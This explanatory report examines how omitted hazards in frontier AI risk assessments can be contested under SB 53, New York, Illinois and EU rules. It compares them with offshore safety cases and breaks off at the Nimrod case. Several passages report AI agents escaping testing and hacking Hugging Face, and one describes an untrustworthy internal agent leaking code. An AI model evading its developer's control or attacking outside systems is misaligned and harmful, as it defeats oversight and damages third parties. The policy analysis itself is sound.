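# How regulators, courts, reviewers and employees can contest hazards left out of AI developers' risk assessments

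## What does it mean to contest an omission in an AI risk assessment?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the kind that run chatbots and write software. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They then write up what they found and which safeguards they put in place. They did this voluntarily at first, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws requiring it. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

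Under all four laws, the developer assesses its own product. If it misses a danger or chooses not to mention one, the assessment will leave it out. Contesting an omission means pointing out such a gap and trying to get it addressed. A regulator might demand answers, an outside reviewer might publish a critique, a campaign group might sue, or an employee might go to the authorities.

### Hazards, risk assessments and safety cases

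A hazard is a source of possible harm. Safety engineers use "risk" to include how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws in software is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and what an attacker could damage.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages. Planning sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification lists the hazards and the events that could follow from them. Analysis estimates likelihood and consequences, evaluation compares the result with the criteria, and mitigation reduces whatever is too high. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, uses "risk assessment" to mean identification, analysis and evaluation together. Nobody can estimate the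 likelihood of a hazard that is not on the list, so an omission in planning or identification carries through to the decision to release the model, however carefully the developer tests everything else.

Some developers and researchers go further and propose safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to deploy because it has identified five hazards and controlled each of them. This argument assumes that the controls work and that no other hazard matters. Test results can support the first premise, but support for the second depends on how well someone searched for other hazards. A specific doubt about the second premise, called a "defeater", can make the whole argument fail even if every test result is correct.

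An omission is a hazard, or a way a hazard could cause harm, that a risk assessment should have covered but did not. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the assessment should have covered it. The duty to do so may come from a statute, the developer's published commitments, or only good engineering practice, and an omission that violates only good practice may break no law.

If a developer lists a hazard and judges it negligible, it has assessed the hazard, perhaps badly, so the dispute is about the estimate rather than an omission. A hazard missing from a published summary may not be an omission either, because it may still appear in the full assessment, which the public seldom sees.

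### Four ways a hazard goes missing

Sometimes a risk assessment omits a hazard because nobody thought of it. That need not be anyone's fault. If there is fault, it lies in how the developer searched for hazards: whom it consulted, how long it looked, and whether it worked through the system methodically or relied on what came to mind. A larger group of people with different backgrounds might have found the hazard.

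A withheld hazard is one that people inside the company knew about and left out. They may have done so because a test result threatened a launch date or a lawyer worried about liability. Outsiders can contest the omission with a legal power to demand documents or with help from an employee who is willing to talk, but extra expertise does them little good.

In other cases the developer set the scope of the assessment so that the hazard fell outside it. Some limit is necessary, since no one can assess everything. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that the scope determines which kinds of impact receive emphasis, and they argue that it must cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. A company might, for example, assess a model as a public chatbot and ignore what it does when the company's own engineers use it internally. Statutes can also limit the scope. California's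 duties apply to "catastrophic risk", a class of very large harms, so a developer can leave out many smaller harms without breaching them.

Finally, a hazard may arise after the assessment was complete, because the model gained new tools, users found new uses for it, or the world around it changed. This is common because the field moves quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, says that risks once thought hypothetical became documented concerns within about a year of the law's passage. Its examples include models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and models that gained unauthorized access to external databases. An assessment that omitted such events might have been reasonable when the developer completed it, so the complaint would be that the developer failed to update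 it.

These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed, after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A reader cannot tell from that news alone whether OpenAI had foreseen such an escape, ruled it out of scope, or never considered it.

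### Why outsiders struggle to see the gap

The developer holds the evidence because it has the unreleased models, the test logs and the staff who ran the tests, while the public mostly gets summaries. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer also sends a state office confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

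There is also no agreed list of hazards against which an outsider could check the developer's. Researchers have published a growing number of taxonomies, but Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A critic who names a missing hazard can therefore expect the developer to reply that it considered the hazard and found it immaterial, and the critic usually has no way to check.

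This arrangement is defensible because companies have much of the relevant expertise, and a legislature that wrote a fixed list of hazards in 2025 would probably have written a poor one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on roughly these grounds, as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government verify the results. How well this works for omissions depends on the verification, because trusting a company won't reveal a hazard it has missed.

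### What a systematic search can find

Engineers' standard way of dealing with unforeseen hazards is to search for them systematically. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at how AI developers described their search for hazards in their safety frameworks. He found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic procedure. He then tried out one such procedure, STPA.

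STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is in wide use in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Older techniques tend to ask which component might break. STPA starts from the idea that accidents happen when control over a process is inadequate, which can occur even if every part does what its designers intended. It has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazardous states of the system that could lead to them.
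2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents.
3. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
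4. For each unsafe command found in this way, the analyst works out why it might happen.

Mylius applied these steps to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. In it, an AI company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for internal research, and the agent might send confidential code outside the company. Mylius listed six possible losses and pursued one, the loss of intellectual property, then pursued one of 18 hazards. Mylius took four unsafe commands, chosen as a cross-section, through to the last step.

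Several of the identified causes were organisational or human. Staff might delay shutting the agent down under commercial pressure to finish the work, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule research managers. The company might assume that its human reviewers could not be persuaded to change their minds. Other causes were technical, such as a safeguard failing because of a software bug when nobody has a way to confirm that it worked. Mylius concluded that addressing these factors would have strengthened the safety case, and that unstructured methods may miss them.

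Mylius's results support only a cautious claim for STPA. He compared them with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive. No second team searched the same scenario by workshop and discussion, so the study doesn't measure how much more STPA finds, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. The company in the scenario was hypothetical. The analysis also took its hazards from an existing threat model and excluded everything that happens before deployment, so it found new routes to a known hazard rather than new hazards. All six losses it considered were losses to the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to other parties, such as harm to national security. Method alone therefore can't cure omissions, because even a thorough search misses what falls outside its boundary.

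The best evidence that STPA works in practice comes from a neighbouring field, the reliability of online services. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to one such service. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He recommends that an AI company run a similar trial and compare the results with the hazards its current methods found. He also wants developers to publish the method they use, which would help critics in particular. Outsiders can ask the third step's questions about any safeguard a developer describes, but drawing an accurate control structure requires details that only insiders have.

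### Who must assess what under the four laws

The three American laws are similar. Each applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address the possibility that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of its models.

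California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the National Law Review gives its start date as 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later. New York's governor signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's wording closely but is stricter in a few places. For example, a New York framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail". New York must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the default of every three months, while California lets the developer set its own reasonable schedule.

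Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify a yearly audit by an independent third party as its distinguishing feature. The law generally takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may see unredacted material, but their task is to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. An auditor could presumably give a clean report to a company that followed its framework but missed a hazard.

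The EU AI Act is more direct. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and they report the results to the European Commission's AI Office.

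| Law | Who must assess | What | Who receives the results | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Public (summaries); Office of Emergency Services (internal use) | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Public (summaries); an office in the Department of Financial Services (internal use) | 1 January 2027 |
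| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Public (summaries and redacted audit report); the state emergency management agency (internal use and audit report); attorney general (audit report) | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risk | AI Office | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |

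### Four questions to ask of any tool

Someone who believes a risk assessment omits a hazard needs to know four things about any legal or practical tool for contesting the omission.

1. What triggers it? Some tools become available when a developer files a document, others only after an incident or an injury. For a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, the second sort comes too late.
2. Who may use it? In New York and Illinois only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties attached to the main duties, and neither act gives private citizens a right to sue over a breach.
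3. What standard must the assessment meet? It makes a great difference whether the developer had to find every foreseeable hazard, to follow its own framework, or merely to avoid misleading statements.
4. What remedy follows? The possibilities run from a published criticism or a fine to an order that the developer redo the assessment or keep the model off the market. A developer can pay a fine and still leave the hazard unexamined.

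## When does leaving out a hazard break the law?

Leaving a hazard out of a risk assessment breaks the law only if the law required the developer to include it. A critic who wants to do more than argue publicly must therefore identify a legal duty that the omission breaches. Laws on frontier AI can impose three such duties: to publish certain documents, to do what those documents promise, and to assess the risks adequately.

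Suppose a developer publishes a safety plan in which it commits to testing its AI for help with biological weapons and for hacking. It runs both sets of tests and publishes the results, but never asks whether its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, might escape its control. The developer has met a duty to publish. It has also met a duty to follow its own plan, because the plan didn't mention escape. A regulator could object only if the developer also had a duty to assess risks adequately.

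### Which duties SB 53 imposes

California's SB 53 plainly requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The act doesn't define a good approach to any of them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

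The rules on reporting results have the same gap. Public summaries cover only assessments the developer conducted under its framework, and confidential summaries cover "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer therefore has nothing to summarise if its framework didn't call for an assessment and it never made one.

An attorney general could still argue that SB 53's wording requires a framework to be adequate. The act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document. A document that omits nuclear weapons, for example, arguably doesn't meet this definition, and courts must interpret the act liberally. The argument is strongest when a framework omits the risks of internal use, because the act specifically requires frameworks to address models that circumvent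 oversight. It is much weaker when a framework covers a class of risk but omits one way that harm could occur.

SB 53's history also makes it hard to read a general duty of adequacy into the law. In 2024 its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wrote a stronger bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The committee calls SB 53 "much narrower" and lists what legislators cut from it to meet objections, including independent audits from 2030. Legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

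### What counts as a catastrophic risk

To fall within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a hazard must pass every test in this table.

| Test | What SB 53 requires | A hazard that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The risk is "foreseeable and material" | One that no reasonable developer could have anticipated |
| Causation | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model materially contributes to the harm | Damage by other software to which the model added nothing important |
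| Size | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion | An attack that injures 40 people and costs $900 million |
| Single incident | The harm arises from one incident | Thousands of unconnected frauds, each of them small |
| Conduct | The model does one of three listed things | A wrong medical answer that many hospitals follow |

The conduct test probably excludes the most hazards. A model meets it by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack also counts, as does an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack that a criminal closely directs may not count, because the direction is a kind of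 oversight. An error by a model running a power grid falls outside the definition even if it kills many people, because it is neither a listed crime nor an evasion of control.

The act excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, though "property" otherwise includes intangible property.

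SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen. If they applied that test to SB 53, a developer couldn't defend an omission just by saying that nobody on its staff had thought of the hazard, though it could still argue that nobody else in the industry had thought of it either.

### How the EU Code deals with hazards nobody listed

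Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty to assess systemic risks and their sources. The Code of Practice implements this duty by requiring signatories to assess four named risks for every covered model and to run a structured search for others.

The developer first lists the risks its model could create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In making this list, it has to consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then decides which of these risks are systemic and writes scenarios showing how each systemic risk might come about.

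This lets a regulator check compliance even when nobody can identify the missing hazard. A signatory that never compiled the list has broken its commitment, even if the list would have revealed nothing. The Code also sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses.

Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale. No company has to sign the Code, so the binding duty is the one in the act, which the European Commission can now enforce.

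### Testing both texts on a $400 million omission

Suppose a developer's assessment leaves out the possibility that its agents escape from a test environment and break into eight outside companies, causing $50 million of damage at each. Nobody is hurt, and the damage totals $400 million.

SB 53 covers the agents' conduct, since they evade control and carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. However, the attack causes $400 million in damage, and the act requires more than $1 billion. A $700 million fall in the value of the victims' shares would bring the total loss to $1.1 billion, but the act ignores lost share value. Three such attacks would cause $1.2 billion in damage, but the damage has to arise from a single incident. The attorney general might argue that the three attacks are a single incident because one escape caused them all. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so the question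 is open.

The developer isn't safe yet, because the definition is about risk and so takes in more than the likeliest outcome. Say that a careful analyst would have given a 90% chance that such a break-in costs $400 million, and a 10% chance that it spreads through a shared software supplier and costs $1.5 billion. The average loss is then

0.9 × $400 million + 0.1 × $1,500 million = $510 million,

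which is about half the threshold. But SB 53 doesn't use the average. A one-in-ten chance of passing $1 billion could itself be a foreseeable and material risk, and in that case the hazard is inside the definition. The omission would still have to breach a duty. If the framework promised to assess escapes, the developer has failed to follow it. If the framework made no such promise, the attorney general is left with the weaker argument that the framework isn't compliant.

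The question is quicker to settle under the Code, because loss of control is one of its four named risks. A signatory that never assessed it has broken its commitment, regardless of the potential damage. If a signatory assessed loss of control but did not consider attacks on outside companies, a breach is harder to show, because the dispute would be about whether its scenarios were good enough.

If the agents instead stayed under control and caused the same $400 million of damage through bookkeeping errors, SB 53 wouldn't cover the hazard. It wouldn't do so even at $4 billion, because careless bookkeeping isn't on its list of conduct. None of the Code's named risks covers the hazard either, so the Code could reach it only through the developer's duty to search for other risks. The developer could argue that the risk isn't systemic, because $400 million is 0.002% of the roughly $20 trillion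 the EU's economy produces each year and, if all the victims are American, the effect on the Union market is hard to see. The open-ended duty to search would make the developer consider the hazard, but the developer might lawfully set it aside.

Something close to the first version happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. A hack that causes too little harm to count as a catastrophe may still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if it meets a separate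 threshold, which in most cases means serious harm must already have happened.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the rule faces no fine under the act.

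An exception covers statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer might write, wrongly, that it knows of no other serious hazards. If it searched thoroughly before writing this, the exception should protect it. If it believed the statement but never searched, it acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. If its staff had found another hazard and the company knew, it has no defence.

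All this assumes that the developer made a statement, but many omissions involve none. American securities law has a well-developed way of treating these. The US Supreme Court considered such an omission in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie stored liquids in large terminals, and much of its business was in a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss it in its public filings. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued for fraud, arguing that a federal regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind.

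The court unanimously rejected Moab's theory. The fraud rule Moab relied on bans untrue statements and omissions that make a statement misleading. Investors can sue under it over half-truths but not over pure omissions, even where another regulation requires the company to speak. The court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

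California courts don't have to follow a federal ruling about a federal rule when they interpret a state law, but they may well reach the same result because SB 53's ban also applies to statements. A transparency report that discusses biological weapons and hacking but never mentions escape is probably what *Macquarie* calls a pure omission. The report contains a half-truth if it says that tests found no sign of the model evading control when those tests covered only chat, not agents.

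The court rejected Moab's argument that investors, knowing companies must disclose known trends, take silence to mean there are none. It reasoned that accepting this would turn a rule against fraud into a rule about disclosure. A similar argument could be made that people read a risk report as complete, so any gap in it misleads them. That argument is somewhat stronger under SB 53, which is a disclosure law to begin with, but a developer could answer it with one sentence saying that its list of hazards is not exhaustive.

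SB 53 is stricter than the securities rule in two respects. First, fraud plaintiffs must show that the company acted with intent or, in most courts, recklessness, whereas SB 53 also covers misleading statements that are honest but unreasonable. Second, some omissions violate SB 53's other duties. If a large developer completes an assessment under its framework but leaves it out of the published summary, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that anyone was misled. The Securities and Exchange Commission can likewise enforce its disclosure rules when investors have no claim for fraud.

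On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit relies partly on a half-truth theory. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them would matter under SB 53's exception, since a company that missed the signs could at least claim good faith. However, the complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part. OpenAI says it is working on the problem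 and, according to The Straits Times, argues that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Unless the law also requires disclosure, a ban on misleading statements will lead careful lawyers to advise developers to say less about how they searched for hazards. A developer that describes its search in detail gives a prosecutor more statements to challenge as misleading than one that publishes only the legal minimum.

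### The Midas Project's accusations

The best-known attempt to use SB 53 against a developer relied on the developer's duty to follow its own framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, taken because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

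The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Midas said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

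OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework requires the safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Midas answered that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

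OpenAI's position looks inconsistent. When it couldn't rule out high cyber capability, it applied the safeguards for that capability, but when it couldn't measure autonomy directly, it accepted indirect evidence and went without the safeguards. That may have been a fair technical judgement, since the proxy tests gave it some evidence, but it left outsiders with no way to settle the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and there is no known ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

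A second accusation, in September 2026, concerned an omission more directly. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The company promised in it to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks named in the EU Code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to Midas, has no category for loss of control. Midas therefore alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish a promised assessment, two months after disclosing that its own agents had escaped.

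OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That answer is hard to defend if the newer document is the framework SB 53 requires, because the act penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

The September accusation shows how a developer can take on a wider duty than California's legislators wrote. SB 53's definition does not include harmful manipulation, one of the four categories, but OpenAI promised to grade models for it, so critics could hold the company to that commitment. OpenAI can also withdraw the promise, because a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes a material change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, told Nolan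 that the law sets a low floor because a company need only pick a voluntary plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary. A company that expects Midas to scrutinize its framework has good reason to promise less in the next version.

### Should the law use a closed list or an open duty?

SB 53's closed definition has advantages. Developers can find out in advance which hazards they must address, which is only fair if the state is going to fine them. The definition is also easier to enforce, because a state lawyer can check whether a framework covers biological weapons without hiring engineers. Under an open duty, the lawyer has to prove that a reasonable developer would have thought of the missing hazard, usually after an accident has made it look obvious. A developer that has to consider every imaginable harm may also cover each one too briefly to study any of them properly.

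But a closed list covers only the hazards legislators were worried about when they wrote it. The Hugging Face hack came less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, and by August even OpenAI wanted the law amended (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A closed list also provides less certainty than it seems to, because a developer still has to guess what "material" and "single incident" mean. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the parties couldn't agree on the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's own policy either.

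The Code's combination of named risks and a search procedure seems better than either alone. The named risks give companies fair notice, and the procedure sets out steps that a company can follow and a regulator can verify. A company can still complete every step and miss a hazard without breaking its commitment, which is reasonable if the aim is to punish careless searching rather than bad luck.

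SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to keep up with the technology. The act doesn't require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the list of hazards.

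## Can a regulator reject a safety case because a hazard is missing?

A regulator can reject a safety case over a missing hazard in industries where the law forbids work from starting until the regulator has accepted the case. For example, the safety case for a British oil or gas platform must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. If the regulator finds one missing, it can refuse the safety case, and the operator can't lawfully start production.

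This kind of system, called a permissioning regime, puts the burden of proof on the company. If a developer never assessed whether its agents might escape, California's attorney general would have to show that the developer broke a legal duty, but a regulator with the British power could withhold permission until the assessment was done.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore industry adopted them after a disaster.

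### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal disc. That evening a second pump failed, and the night shift started the first one without knowing the valve was gone. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The fire burst the gas pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died.

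Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform a month before the explosion and missed the weaknesses in how the crew controlled maintenance work. Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. Occidental had received warnings about what a long fire fed by high-pressure gas could do to the platform, but its managers did not act because they thought such a fire was too unlikely.

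Cullen recommended that every operator systematically assess its major hazards and submit the assessment to the regulator as a safety case. He thought the main benefit would be that companies satisfied themselves their operations were safe, with the regulator as a check. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The first offshore safety case regulations took effect in 1993.

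### How an operator gets a safety case accepted

The current rules are the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. The HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator enforce them together. The process for a new production platform runs roughly as follows.

1. The operator notifies the regulator of the design early enough to take account of its comments. Moving the living quarters away from the gas equipment is much cheaper on paper than at sea.
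2. The operator submits the safety case at least six months before it plans to start operating. The document describes the platform, the hazards, the measures that control them and the company's management system.
3. Specialists in fields such as fire, structures and wells assess the document. The HSE's published principles tell them to expect a systematic search for all reasonably foreseeable major-accident hazards, including the sequences of events that could set them off.
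4. The specialists send questions and objections. The operator answers them, does more analysis or rewrites part of the case.
5. The regulator accepts the safety case or refuses it. The operator may not run the platform without acceptance.
6. After acceptance, the operator must follow the procedures in the safety case and keep it up to date. Material changes need a fresh acceptance. The operator must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator tells it to.

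The central requirement for omissions is that the safety case demonstrate that "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident have been identified". Nobody could prove this literally, because nobody can list the hazards they haven't thought of. In practice, assessors look at how the operator searched for hazards and compare the results with what they know about accidents on similar platforms. A gap in the search or the results gives them a reason to reject the safety case.

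The definition of a major accident is also much wider than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A fire or explosion can qualify if it has significant potential to kill or seriously injure people on the platform, with no minimum of 50 casualties.

Acceptance means the regulator considers the operator's approach capable of controlling the risks if the operator does what it has described. The regulator isn't certifying that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible for hazards they both missed. Acceptance can also be challenged in court, as Australian litigation over offshore environment plans shows.

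### Why refusal rates say little

By November 1995 the HSE had accepted a safety case for every British offshore installation. That could mean that operators did excellent work, that the HSE was lenient, or that it made operators fix poor safety cases before accepting them.

Under the third explanation, final refusals are a bad measure of how strict a regulator is. Suppose a regulator receives 50 safety cases, sends 20 back because of missing hazards, and accepts all 20 after revision. Its refusal rate is zero, although it contested omissions in 40% of the cases. The rules for Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, have a similar effect because it must normally give an operator the chance to revise and resubmit a safety case before rejecting it.

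A better measure would be the number of hazards that operators added between the first submission and acceptance. There appears to be no published count of these additions for either country, or of safety cases refused specifically because a hazard was missing. The threat of refusal probably accounts for many of the additions, because an operator with an expensive platform waiting to produce has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. This is an inference from operators' incentives, and refusal statistics could not confirm it.

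### Did safety cases make platforms safer?

No British offshore installation has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect. This is encouraging, but such disasters were rare to begin with. If they had struck at random once every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years since 1993 would be

e^(−33/25) ≈ 0.27,

or about 27%, even if the regulations had achieved nothing.

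Smaller accidents happen more often, so they give better statistics. The HSE counted 61 major and significant oil and gas releases in 2008/09, the fewest since it took over offshore regulation, and 85 the following year. These releases matter because a fire like Piper Alpha's begins with a leak, but the number also depends on the age of the equipment, how many platforms are operating and how carefully companies report leaks.

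Even a steady fall would be hard to attribute to safety cases. Within a few years of the disaster, the government also changed the regulator and tightened rules on pipeline valves and fire protection. Companies across the industry may also have become more careful after seeing a competitor's platform burn. No group of similar British platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

An accepted safety case can also coexist with poor practice. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations with accepted safety cases to see how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment. It found wide variations and serious weaknesses. An operator can identify a hazard, describe a good safeguard and then fail to maintain it.

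The offshore record makes it plausible that compulsory safety cases reduce accidents, but it doesn't show by how much. It provides even less evidence of how often the regulator finds a hazard that the operator missed.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died.

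Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had escaped during refuelling, most probably because a tank overflowed, and had reached a compartment on the right side of the aircraft. A duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran through that compartment. Insulation did not fully cover the duct, and the fuel ignited when it touched the exposed parts.

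The danger had built up over decades. The original design included part of the hot-air system, engineers later extended it, and the RAF added mid-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War. Each of these affected how dangerous the others were, so a safety case should have assessed them together. The Ministry of Defence commissioned one for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

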